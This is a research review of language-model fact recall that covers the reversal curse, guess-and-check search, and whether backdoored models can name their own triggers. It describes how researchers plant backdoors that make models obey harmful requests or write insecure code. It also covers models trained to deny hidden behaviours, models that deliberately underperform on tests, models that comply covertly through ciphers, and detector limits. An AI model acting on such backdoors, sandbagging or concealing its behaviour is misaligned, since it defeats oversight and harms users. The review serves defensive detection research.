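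Much of the difficulty seems to be in starting the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the improvement didn't come just from having a token to continue from. In people, the first sound of a word can similarly end a tip-of-the-tongue state.

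A first token also narrows down the possible answers, so a model could use it to make a better guess about a fact it had never stored. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared right starts with wrong ones of the same type that the models had considered about equally likely. The models continued the right starts more confidently, as one would expect if they had stored something about the answer. When the models reasoned several times about the questions that the first token had corrected, they also solved most of them. But making the models try different first letters, chosen without knowledge of the answer, improved accuracy little because the models still preferred their own wrong start.

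### Training models to recall more

If the right answer is in the weights but has a low probability, training can raise that probability without teaching the model the fact. Two recent studies did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt) first compares existing models with and without the instruction to think step by step. Although the models already reasoned by default, the instruction raised their accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. On maths problems, it helped only one of the four models. The difference probably arises because developers had trained these models to reason about maths and code but not to search their own memory.

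Ma and Hewitt then rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for correct answers to trivia questions. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly, including on sets of questions it hadn't trained on:

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The change on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant. The training made the model's reasoning slightly longer but not visibly better. Where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the trained model often gave the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to an invented Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid, while the trained one wrote "Rudyard Kipling" immediately. Training may therefore have improved the model's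 first guess more than its search for an answer.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation, because it reports large gains from models that didn't reason. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Prompting the original models to reason step by step produced smaller gains, and sometimes none.

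Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question. After training, the models were much more likely to correctly answer a question they had failed before if the right answer had sometimes appeared in those samples. Of the questions they had failed, they now correctly answered about 52 percent of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 percent of those where it had never appeared. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had already stored these facts, since the training could not have taught them. Some of the new correct answers may just be better guesses. But when the researchers allowed 256 attempts per question, the untrained models mostly caught up with the trained ones, so the training had largely made rare correct answers common.

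The method did not help on SimpleQA, where the original models scored only about 4 or 5 percent. It needs the right answer to appear occasionally during training, so that there is something to reward. Models of this size may also not have stored most of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

### Reversed facts that turn out not to be lost

WikiProfile's results also seem to contradict the experiments in which models learned invented facts and then scored zero on reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 reliably answered the forward questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 percent. Thinking added about 12 points to the forward score and 19 to the reverse score, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap narrowed in nine of the 13 models, and the exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 models.

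The direction of a question still mattered more than its wording. Each recall question came in two versions, one close to Wikipedia's text and one in everyday language, and none of 104 comparisons between the two showed a significant difference. For 40 to 50 percent of the facts that the larger models got wrong without thinking, they got only the reverse questions wrong.

When the questions were multiple-choice, however, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and in nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. This doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question gives the model the answer as one of the options. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and its options include Love and Money. A model can start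 from the band's name, recall its bassist, which is the order in the Wikipedia article, and match his name to the one in the question. It needs no link from Paterson to the band. A model could therefore do well on such a test if it had stored every fact in the forward direction only, or if it had the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence for.

The training text probably explains most of the difference between natural and invented facts. A model sees an invented fact only in the order the researchers chose. WikiProfile classifies a question as forward or reverse by the order of two names in a single Wikipedia passage, but other pages may use the opposite order. For example, an article about Oasis may mention the Boardwalk club, while a history of the club mentions Oasis. A question that is reverse for the article is forward for the history, so a model trained on both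 can answer it without reversing the fact.

GPT-5's 74 percent could therefore be an average over two kinds of fact: those that appeared in its training text in both orders, which it recalls easily, and those that appeared in only one, which it can hardly recall in reverse. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not released the text. But controlled tests still show the reversal curse. When Ma and colleagues trained a model only on forward facts in 2026, its success rate on reverse questions was near zero. The difficulty with obscure pages also fits, since rarely mentioned facts are the most likely to appear in only one order, and WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if the model also answers the reverse questions.

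The reverse questions in WikiProfile also tend to contain more clues. Calderon and colleagues wanted each question to have only one right answer, and a reversed fact often has several. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many other films may have too, so the reverse question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there. A model could answer from the director's name alone, without any link from the festival to the film. In the experiments with invented celebrities, the question gave only the description that had followed the name in training.

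For the same reasons, it is unclear how thinking helped GPT-5 gain 19 points on reverse questions. The model may have recalled a document that states the fact in the opposite order, or found the answer through an extra detail in the question. It may also have named candidates and checked each one against the forward fact. Of these methods, only naming and checking candidates can work when training text states a fact in only one order and the question contains no second cue.

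## When can a model reach a reversed fact by guessing and checking?

Suppose a model has to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and its training text always put his name before hers. It can't recall his name from hers, but it can go through famous people and recall each one's mother. It writes that Brad Pitt's mother is called Jane, then that Tom Hanks's mother was called Janet, and neither matches. When it reaches Tom Cruise, it writes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which matches the question, and it stops. Each recall goes from child to mother, the same order as in the training text. The model then only has to compare two names in its context, which is easy even for small models.

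Guessing and checking can work for any reversed fact in principle, but in practice its success depends on how many candidates the model has to go through and how reliably it can identify the right one.

### The arithmetic of a search

By the pass@k formula, *n* independent guesses that each have probability *q* of being right will include the right answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

The invented people in *The Reversal Curse* came in sets of thirty. A model that picked names from one set at random would have a *q* of 1/30, and twenty guesses would have a 49 percent chance of including the right name. If the model wrote its guesses in one chain of thought and never repeated a name, the chance would be 67 percent. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, it would need 693 independent guesses for an even chance of including the right one.

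The model must also recognise the right name when it gets there. Suppose there are *N* candidates, one of them right, and the check accepts the right one with probability *t* and each wrong one with probability *f*. If the model checks them all, it accepts *t* right candidates and (N − 1)f wrong ones on average, so the probability that an accepted candidate is right is

t / (t + (N − 1)f)

With *t* at 0.9, this gives the following percentages:

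| Wrong candidates accepted (*f*) | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32 | 0.9 |
| 1 percent | 83 | 8 |
| 0.1 percent | 98 | 47 |
| 0.01 percent | 99.8 | 90 |

A check that wrongly accepts one candidate in a hundred is good enough for a list of 20 but nearly useless for a list of 1,000. Stopping at the first match makes little difference, since the model would still choose the right answer about 82 percent of the time on the short list and 9 percent on the long one.

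A low *t* mainly makes the model miss correct answers, because it can never find the people whose parents it can't recall, however long it searches. But even if *t* fell to 0.79, the rate at which GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents in 2023, an accepted candidate on the short list would still be right 81 percent of the time.

### When the question supplies the list

A multiple-choice question does the guessing for the model. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. They then asked about each person in open questions and in multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in percent:

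| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | The name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | The description | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | The name | 5–11 | 24–28 |
| Description first | The description | 85–94 | 22–31 |

(The scores for open questions measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response, so low scores may just be chance overlap.)

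In the second row, the models were given the guesses and only had to check them. They could hardly ever produce a name from its description, but they usually picked the right name from four options, because each name was a forward cue for its description.

The last row is much stranger. Without options, these models named the person 85 to 94 percent of the time, but when they chose from a list that included the right name, they did about as well as chance. To choose correctly, they only had to answer as before and find that answer in the list. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

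Lin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a thinking bias. When a question about a person contains names, the models start their recall from the names, and this fails if training always put the description first. To test this explanation, they prompted four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and training had put the description first, 71 to 89 percent of the facts began with a name. For real celebrities, the original models began with a name more than 90 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues also measured how much different words in the question influenced the choice, and found that names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

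Writing down a fact raised some scores and lowered others. When the question gave a name and training had put names first, three of the four models rose from 65–68 percent to 96–97 percent. When the question gave a description and the options were names, all four got worse on the same facts. One of Meta's Llama 2 models fell from 70 to 49 percent. The likely reason is that the prompt asked for a single fact. With one name in the question, it's obvious which fact to recall, but with four names the model has to pick one before recalling anything about any of them. Lin and colleagues didn't test a proper search, which would recall a fact about each option.

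For facts learned description first, writing did help three of the models when the question gave the description. Their scores rose from 27–29 percent to 42–48 percent, still only about half of what they scored with no options.

The bias was hard to train away. Extending training from 3 passes over the data to 20 left the models at chance on the description-first facts. Adding worked multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved answers only about those other people. The gap-filling objective that Lv and colleagues had used against the reversal curse raised accuracy on open reverse questions to around 90 percent, but multiple-choice scores on description-first facts stayed between about 25 and 33 percent. It isn't clear how far these results apply to current models, because Calderon and colleagues found that current models recognise the answers to reverse questions about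 as well as the answers to forward ones.

### A check or a restated guess?

In one response printed by Lin and colleagues, the model appears to check its guess but doesn't. It had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to match that description to one of four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and chose Pendleton, citing this as its reason. It had taken the description from the question and attached it to its own guess.

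The model invented a Pakistani writer for *Plain Tales from the Hills* in a similar way. In the reasoning reproduced in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, it guessed Abdul Hamid, wrote "Let's check", repeated that the book was by Abdul Hamid, and concluded "Yes".

To check a candidate properly, the model must recall what it knows about the candidate before comparing this with the question. That is hard within a chain of thought, because the question is still in the context and the model can copy the mother's name from it instead of recalling it. A program could avoid this by asking the model for each candidate's mother in a separate conversation that never mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

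The simplest check is to show a model an answer and ask whether it is correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, did this with Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 trivia questions. The model confirmed 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. When shown wrong answers it had not produced itself, it accepted about 31 percent of the plausible ones and very few of the unrelated ones. On a list of 20 equally plausible candidates, an *f* of 31 percent would mean that only about 14 percent of accepted answers were right.

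These figures probably understate how well a careful search would work, because the model answered only yes or no, without first writing down what it knew about the answer. A wrong candidate would pass a proper forward check only if the model named the candidate's mother as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which should be rare if the model isn't copying. Nobody seems to have measured *f* for this kind of check, although the results in the table above depend heavily on it.

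A model may be especially likely to accept its own wrong guesses. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judgement took place in a fresh context, and the models weren't told where the answers came from. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself. Questions about medical images are very different from questions about celebrities' mothers, but the result suggests that a check in a separate conversation isn't fully independent, even though it stops the model from copying its earlier answer.

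There is some better news for checking in work by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, who fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All eight learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could reliably produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to confirm it. So a model may be able to check a fact that it has trouble recalling. (The study did not test reversed facts.)

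Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A model checking guesses about who holds an office might therefore wrongly accept the previous holder as well as the current one.

### Training a model to search

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) report the most direct test of guessing and checking in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about 120 invented people. For 60 of them, the name always came before the description. They next fine-tuned the model on a few written examples of proposing names and checking each one, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that included the descriptions of 30 of the 60. Finally, they tested whether it could name the other 30 from their descriptions.

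A model with only the first stage of training answered none of the questions correctly, even with 16 attempts at each. The model trained to search answered some correctly, and more when given more attempts. But its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt.

In one successful case, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and Maxwell Alderwood wrote mysteries. It rejected more than twenty people this way before it reached Dominic Mullins, recalled the Kraken and identified him as the match. It then checked a few more names. This was a real search, because the model recalled a different description for nearly every name instead of copying the one in the question.

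It was also slow and not very accurate. The model tried nearly thirty names in total. Thirty names picked at random from 120 would include the right one only a quarter of the time, which may explain much of the low accuracy on single attempts. The model also credited two people with the same mystery series, and two with unearthing the same ancient city. It may have made some of its mistakes by imitating the examples, which were written under instructions to include confident mistakes followed by corrections, but it never corrected these two.

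The experiment gave the model a lot of help finding candidates. Chaudhry and colleagues included 120 training examples solely to make it produce a random name from the set. Without them, it might never have proposed the people it knew only in name-first form. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can produce a name as an answer only if that name was an answer somewhere in training. The question also began by mentioning "Krenith", which seems to have been a label for this set of people and would have been a cue for their names.

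Practice at searching carries over to new facts, whereas adding reversed sentences to the training text does not. Chaudhry and colleagues also taught the model two sets of invented categories and gave it practice questions about only one of them. On the other set, a model whose training data included extra, reworded versions of the practised facts did no better than one trained without them. The model that had learned to reason did better than both, even on reversals it couldn't work out from other facts. On those reversals, it still did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

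### Whether a model thinks to search

Models without this special training do sometimes list candidates. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning models answering simple factual questions tend to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a hypothetical search. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained on trivia was asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. It considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, then recalled a fuller form of the dam's name and its location on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and settled on Mexico. The river and the state were new information about the candidate, so this was at least partly a real check.

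But these searches are short. That model's reasoning on trivia questions averaged about 107 tokens, enough to try perhaps five candidates at the rate of the free-diver search. At that rate, trying 1,000 celebrities would take roughly 20,000 tokens. Many current models can write that many, but they would have to do so for a plain factual question and keep track of which celebrities they had already tried.

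To guess and check, a model also needs a cue that produces candidates. The category "famous actors" yields many names, and a question that mentions the son's profession or nationality narrows them down. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son were a plumber whose name appeared on one web page, no category would bring up his name, and the model would have nothing to check. The same is true of a trigger that a model learned in training, because it could be almost any phrase.

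## Can a model name the trigger of its own learned behaviour?

Researchers study triggers by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that pair a trigger, a certain word or phrase in the user's message, with an unwanted reply, such as insecure code. The resulting model has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to carry out the behaviour if the phrase appears. The trigger always comes before the behaviour, so to name its trigger, a model must work backwards, as it must to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

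In one respect the trigger is the harder case. A model that trains on a sentence about Tom Cruise and his mother practises predicting every word in it, including his name (though not from hers). Fine-tuning on conversations often covers only the replies. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted their backdoors by minimising

loss = −Σₜ log P(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where *c* is the user's message, including any trigger, and rₜ is the reply's token number *t*. The sum has no term for the words of the message. Training therefore teaches the model how to respond to the trigger but gives it no practice in writing the trigger, from any cue. The experiments with invented names suggested that a model needs some practice of this kind before it can reverse a fact.

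### Describing a tendency

Models can describe some of what fine-tuning has taught them. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper for which they trained models on examples of a behaviour that never described it. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, can state that the code it writes is insecure, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. The ranges in the table cover two ways of fine-tuning and, in the last row, two secret words:

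| What the model had learned to do | Answers that described it correctly, percent |
|---|---|
| Prefer risky bets to safe ones | 100 |
| Write insecure code | 82–85 |
| Get the user to say a secret word | 56–72 |

Some of the questions offered only two answers, such as "secure" or "insecure", so a model could get half of those right by guessing. Others were harder, including one that asked the model to pick its secret word from a list of ten.

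These successes may not involve recalling a fact. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that this sort of fine-tuning often amounts to adding nearly the same vector to the model's internal activity whatever the input, which pushes the model towards a general concept such as risk. That push makes the model choose the risky bet and also answer "risky" when asked to describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions by adding a single vector to the model.

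A constant push towards risk carries no information about what switches a behaviour on. Betley and colleagues also tested whether models that took risks only when a trigger was in the prompt could tell that they had a trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B and four different triggers. The models obeyed their triggers almost perfectly on new examples but were worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results, so this ability probably depends on the model or on details of the training.

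Wang and colleagues also tentatively explain how the model stores its trigger. They could create the backdoor by adding one fixed vector just before the reply, whether or not the trigger was present. This vector seems to change how the model searches the earlier text, so that the search matches something in the trigger if it is there and nothing otherwise. When they restored the original search pattern in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. If this is right, the model has stored a detector that responds when the phrase appears but doesn't help the model write the phrase.

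### Adding reversed examples

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues showed models an example of their learned behaviour, asked for a message that would produce it, and checked whether the message contained the trigger. Shen and colleagues say that even the advanced models among these could not state their triggers after ordinary training, and attribute the failure to the reversal curse.

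The remedy that worked is good evidence for this diagnosis. Betley and colleagues added a flipped copy of each training example, in which the model reads the reply and writes the message that led to it. The model must then produce the trigger, with the behaviour as the cue. A developer can do this without knowing which examples contain a trigger, because the method flips all of them. Shen and colleagues report that it worked on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

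Shen and colleagues then tried it on two smaller models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-word trigger that made it comply with harmful requests, and they gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder a short phrase about the date that made it write insecure code. Each model trained on 10,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger, and one version of each also trained on 10,000 flipped copies. The researchers then explained to the model what a backdoor is and which behaviour to look for, told it to reason about itself, and asked it to propose one trigger. They scored each proposal *s′* against the true trigger *s* by

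score = |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

which is the share of the pieces in either phrase that appear in both. An exact match scores 1 and a partly correct phrase scores something in between. For each of 100 requests, they kept the best score from *k* proposals.

After ordinary training, both models scored 0, however many proposals they made. With the flipped examples, they scored 0.02 and 0.042 when *k* was 200. These scores overstate how well the models can name their triggers, because someone who already knew the trigger chose the best proposal each time. If all the successes were exact matches and equally likely for every request, a score of 0.02 would mean the model named its trigger about once in 10,000 proposals.

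Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the reasoning ability the task needs, and that Betley and colleagues used simpler backdoors. The cue may also matter. The flipped examples taught the models to go from an actual reply to a whole message. In the test, the models saw a general description of the behaviour and a request without the trigger, and had to produce the trigger alone. If they failed because the cue was unfamiliar, they might have done better if shown an example of the insecure code itself.

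### Rewarding triggers that work

Shen and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to the models that had trained on flipped examples. They added three backdoors to the first two, making five. The new triggers were a fixed sequence of four short tokens, an odd two-word phrase, and a rare character repeated ten times.

During this training, the model reasons in writing and proposes a trigger. A program adds the proposal to ten requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and another model judges whether each reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The reward is

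R = (E + E × L) / 2

where *E* is the share of the ten replies that show the behaviour and *L* is a score for brevity. *L* is 1 for a single token, falls to about a half at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A one-token proposal that works nine times out of ten earns 0.9, and a 20-token proposal that works equally often earns about 0.69. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is. The true trigger does not appear in the formula, so a developer who knows the behaviour but not the trigger can still calculate the reward.

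With five proposals per request, the models scored at most 0.008 before this stage and between 0.54 and 1.0 after it. The model whose trigger was a repeated character scored about 0.55. It proposed five repeats instead of ten, and five were enough to set off the behaviour.

The main obstacle was that early successes were rare. The training method compares eight proposals for the same request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When all eight receive no reward, the model learns nothing from them. If the model writes the right trigger once in 1,000 proposals, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain it. Shen and colleagues therefore stored promising proposals and used them to replace a tenth of the model's own proposals in later groups. In a test on another trigger without this store, the model produced the correct phrase 13 times during training but never settled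 on it, and the average reward stuck at about 0.3.

For four of the five backdoors, the reward stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. With the one-word trigger, it reached about 0.8 within roughly the first 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition and to the "aha" moments reported in other reinforcement learning. But one would expect the training method to produce a sudden rise even without any moment of insight. Each success makes the right proposal more common, so more groups contain it and the model learns faster. Once the model writes it one time in ten, more than half of all groups include it. The exception, the coding model, also fits this explanation. It found many phrases that were not its trigger but still led to insecure code, so it earned some reward from early on and improved gradually.

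### Did the models recall their triggers or find them?

A model reasoning on its own has no frozen copy to test its ideas on. By the settings Shen and colleagues report, each of their models had about 8,000 proposals to learn from, and the frozen copy answered about 80,000 requests to test them. This is a search with a reliable external check. It resembles finding a woman's son by guessing sons and recalling their mothers, except that a model can check those guesses itself in writing. A model could also write down a possible trigger and predict how it would respond, but the experiment does not test whether such predictions are accurate.

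The written reasoning also seems to contribute little to the answer. In an example from the end of training, the model comments on the request, notes that it might be harmful, and then names the right trigger without any step leading to it. By this point the training has changed the weights, so the model can probably recall the trigger directly when it sees this kind of question, but thousands of rewarded trials have strengthened or created the association it recalls.

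Still, a blind search would probably have failed, because a model is very unlikely to hit on an odd two-word phrase or a particular sequence of four tokens by chance. Reinforcement learning also failed to make a model aware of the trigger without prior training on flipped examples. Those examples must therefore have helped, even though they barely raised the scores by themselves. The simplest explanation is that they led the model to name the trigger on rare occasions, which reinforcement learning then made common.

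It is less clear that the flipped examples linked the trigger to the behaviour. They may only have made the model more likely to write the trigger whenever it produced text that might belong in a user's message. The same doubt arose over the model that could name Tom Cruise after training only on facts about him. Each of Shen and colleagues' models had a single backdoor, so the experiment can't separate the two possibilities. An experiment could separate them by testing whether a model with several backdoors can match each trigger to its behaviour.

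Some triggers are also easier to guess than others. The one-word trigger is a well-known computing command that gives a user extra permissions, so a person might guess that it unlocks forbidden behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B never proposed it after ordinary training, but in a search with rewards, even partly successful guesses can lead the model towards the answer. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Betley and colleagues' results with flipped examples suggest that a larger one might need less help.

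The method is still useful for defence. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to retrain the model that had the one-word backdoor, and the share of harmful requests it obeyed when the trigger was present fell from 79 to 5 percent. Retraining with triggers proposed before the reinforcement learning lowered the share only to 71 percent.

### Training models to report on themselves

Another approach gives a model practice in answering questions about its own training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each version brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a code with the right first three digits. The researchers then used 4,660 of the versions to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any version, to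 make the model name its hidden topic. They kept the other 100 for the test.

Two models with 4 billion parameters averaged about 4.8 with the adapter and about 1.2 without it, on a five-point scale for how closely the answer matched the true topic. The adapter worked almost as well on versions whose trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training, so it evidently did not need to identify the trigger to name the topic.

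When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three digits instead, it got none of the 100 right, and the result was the same on all five models they tried. Random guessing would average only half a correct answer in 500 attempts, so the result doesn't rule out a very weak ability, but it makes a success rate above about 0.6 percent unlikely. Training on thousands of worked examples made no visible difference, just as 50,000 practice questions had not helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models name people from their biographies.

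Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be a harder problem in itself. They compare it to a program that scrambles whatever the user types and answers "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may answer "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so could take an enormous search. They admit that this is partly speculation, and it doesn't seem to hold for every backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of backdoored models with those of clean ones and identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases, without running the suspect model. Those models were small and their triggers were words rather than digits, but the result shows that an outsider can read information about a trigger from the weights in some cases.

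*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the main work of this kind from that year, trains a single adapter using hundreds of fine-tuned models with many kinds of known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling worse when asked to correct it. The paper then applies the adapter to AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained to deny. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool.

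Shenoy and colleagues tested the same adapter on nine models that refused harmful requests in plain text but obeyed them in a cipher. For seven of the nine, they could identify the covert behaviour from the adapter's reports at least once, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, and training had never treated them as part of the model's own behaviour. The loss formula has the same gap between behaviours and triggers.

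The adapter sometimes produces the wrong condition. Two other models in the study deliberately did badly on tests, and the adapter made them report that they would answer wrongly unless the user gave a password, a kind of condition found in the adapter's own training examples. False reports are common in general, and models with none of the behaviours in the training set still tend to report one of them.

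Among Qwen3 models, the adapter's success rate on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without the adapter, all sizes stayed below 10 percent. A report could count as correct just for identifying the right category of behaviour, so these percentages don't show how often a model described the condition accurately.

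Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They tested the method on seven behaviours, most of which appeared only under certain conditions, and on one ordinary model. For each question, they sampled five answers and counted a success if any described the behaviour, again without requiring it to name the trigger. Their adapters succeeded on 66 percent of questions, compared with 39 percent for the adapter by Shenoy and colleagues. Of all the answers their adapters gave, 29 percent described an invented behaviour, compared with 59 percent for the earlier adapter.

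One of their tests suggests that such reports reflect what the model has learned. They saved copies of a model at several points while it was learning to switch to French in response to a trigger. Adapters elicited correct reports on at most 8 percent of questions from copies that rarely responded to the trigger, and on more than 50 percent from copies that usually did, even though every adapter used the same data. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, later extended the approach to unplanned side effects, such as a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests, using 213 publicly available models.

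### Reaching the trigger from another cue

A model that can't recall its trigger from the behaviour may still reveal it when prompted another way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and that techniques for extracting memorised text can make them leak these examples. The paper's scanner reconstructs the trigger from the leaked text. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and rebuilt working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. It is designed for fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary with the context.

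*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the simpler method of feeding a model's replies back to it as if a user had written them. Some backdoored models drift towards the subject of their backdoor and then write its trigger, which sets off the behaviour on the next turn. This probably happens because the loop makes the model imitate a user, and 80 percent of the user messages in its fine-tuning data contained a trigger. The share was mostly 10 percent in Shen and colleagues' data, so a loop might work much less well on models trained on that data.

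These methods look for particular strings of text. A model that schemes would more likely respond to a situation that many different texts could convey, such as the arrival of a certain year. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to find this kind of trigger with tools that read and alter a model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

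## How well do models recall documents that describe their own situation?

To use a stored paper about a safety test, a model has to recall the paper from a prompt that doesn't mention it. Berglund and colleagues set up a small version of this problem in *Taken out of context*, with invented chatbots in place of safety tests.

### Acting on a description

The researchers made up seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers every question in German, and Aardvark is given the name of a country and replies with that country's international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of these chatbots but never on examples of their replies. To test a model on Pangolin, they used a prompt that named the chatbot, gave its input as "What's the weather like?", and stopped where its reply should begin. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to recall from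 its weights that Pangolin answers in German, and then reply in German itself.

| Training documents | What the prompt names | Links the model needs | Score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times | The chatbot | Name to task | At most 6 |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | The chatbot | Name to task | 17 |
| The same, plus examples of three other chatbots at work | The chatbot | Name to task | 37 |
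| The same, plus documents linking each chatbot to a company and a feature | The company or feature | Company or feature to name, then name to task | 9 |

The first three rows are for the largest GPT-3, which scored about 2 percent before any of this training. The last row gives the best score of any model, from a 13-billion-parameter Llama-1.

In the first row, the training sentence already gave the chatbot's name before its task, the order the test required, so direction can't explain the failure. The problem was a lack of variety in the training text. ChatGPT wrote the 300 paraphrases, and when the researchers replaced only a tenth of the repeats with paraphrases, keeping the number of documents fixed, the model did better than it had without training. Examples of other chatbots at work raised the score further, but only alongside paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed several versions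 of each biography, probably for the same reason.

Even with paraphrases, results varied widely around the 37 percent average. The largest GPT-3 always succeeded as the chatbot that replies to everything with one fixed phrase, and it gave the right calling code about 60 percent of the time, but it never answered in German when the task required it. When the researchers asked models to state a chatbot's task instead of performing it, even the smallest models learned to do so about as well as the test allowed. A model can therefore recall a description of how it should behave and still not behave that way.

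The last row is closest to the situation of a real model under test, whose prompt may mention something associated with a document but not the document's subject. In this case the prompt mentioned only an alias, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" or the assistant made by a company called Latent. One set of documents linked these aliases to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, but no document mentioned both an alias and the task.

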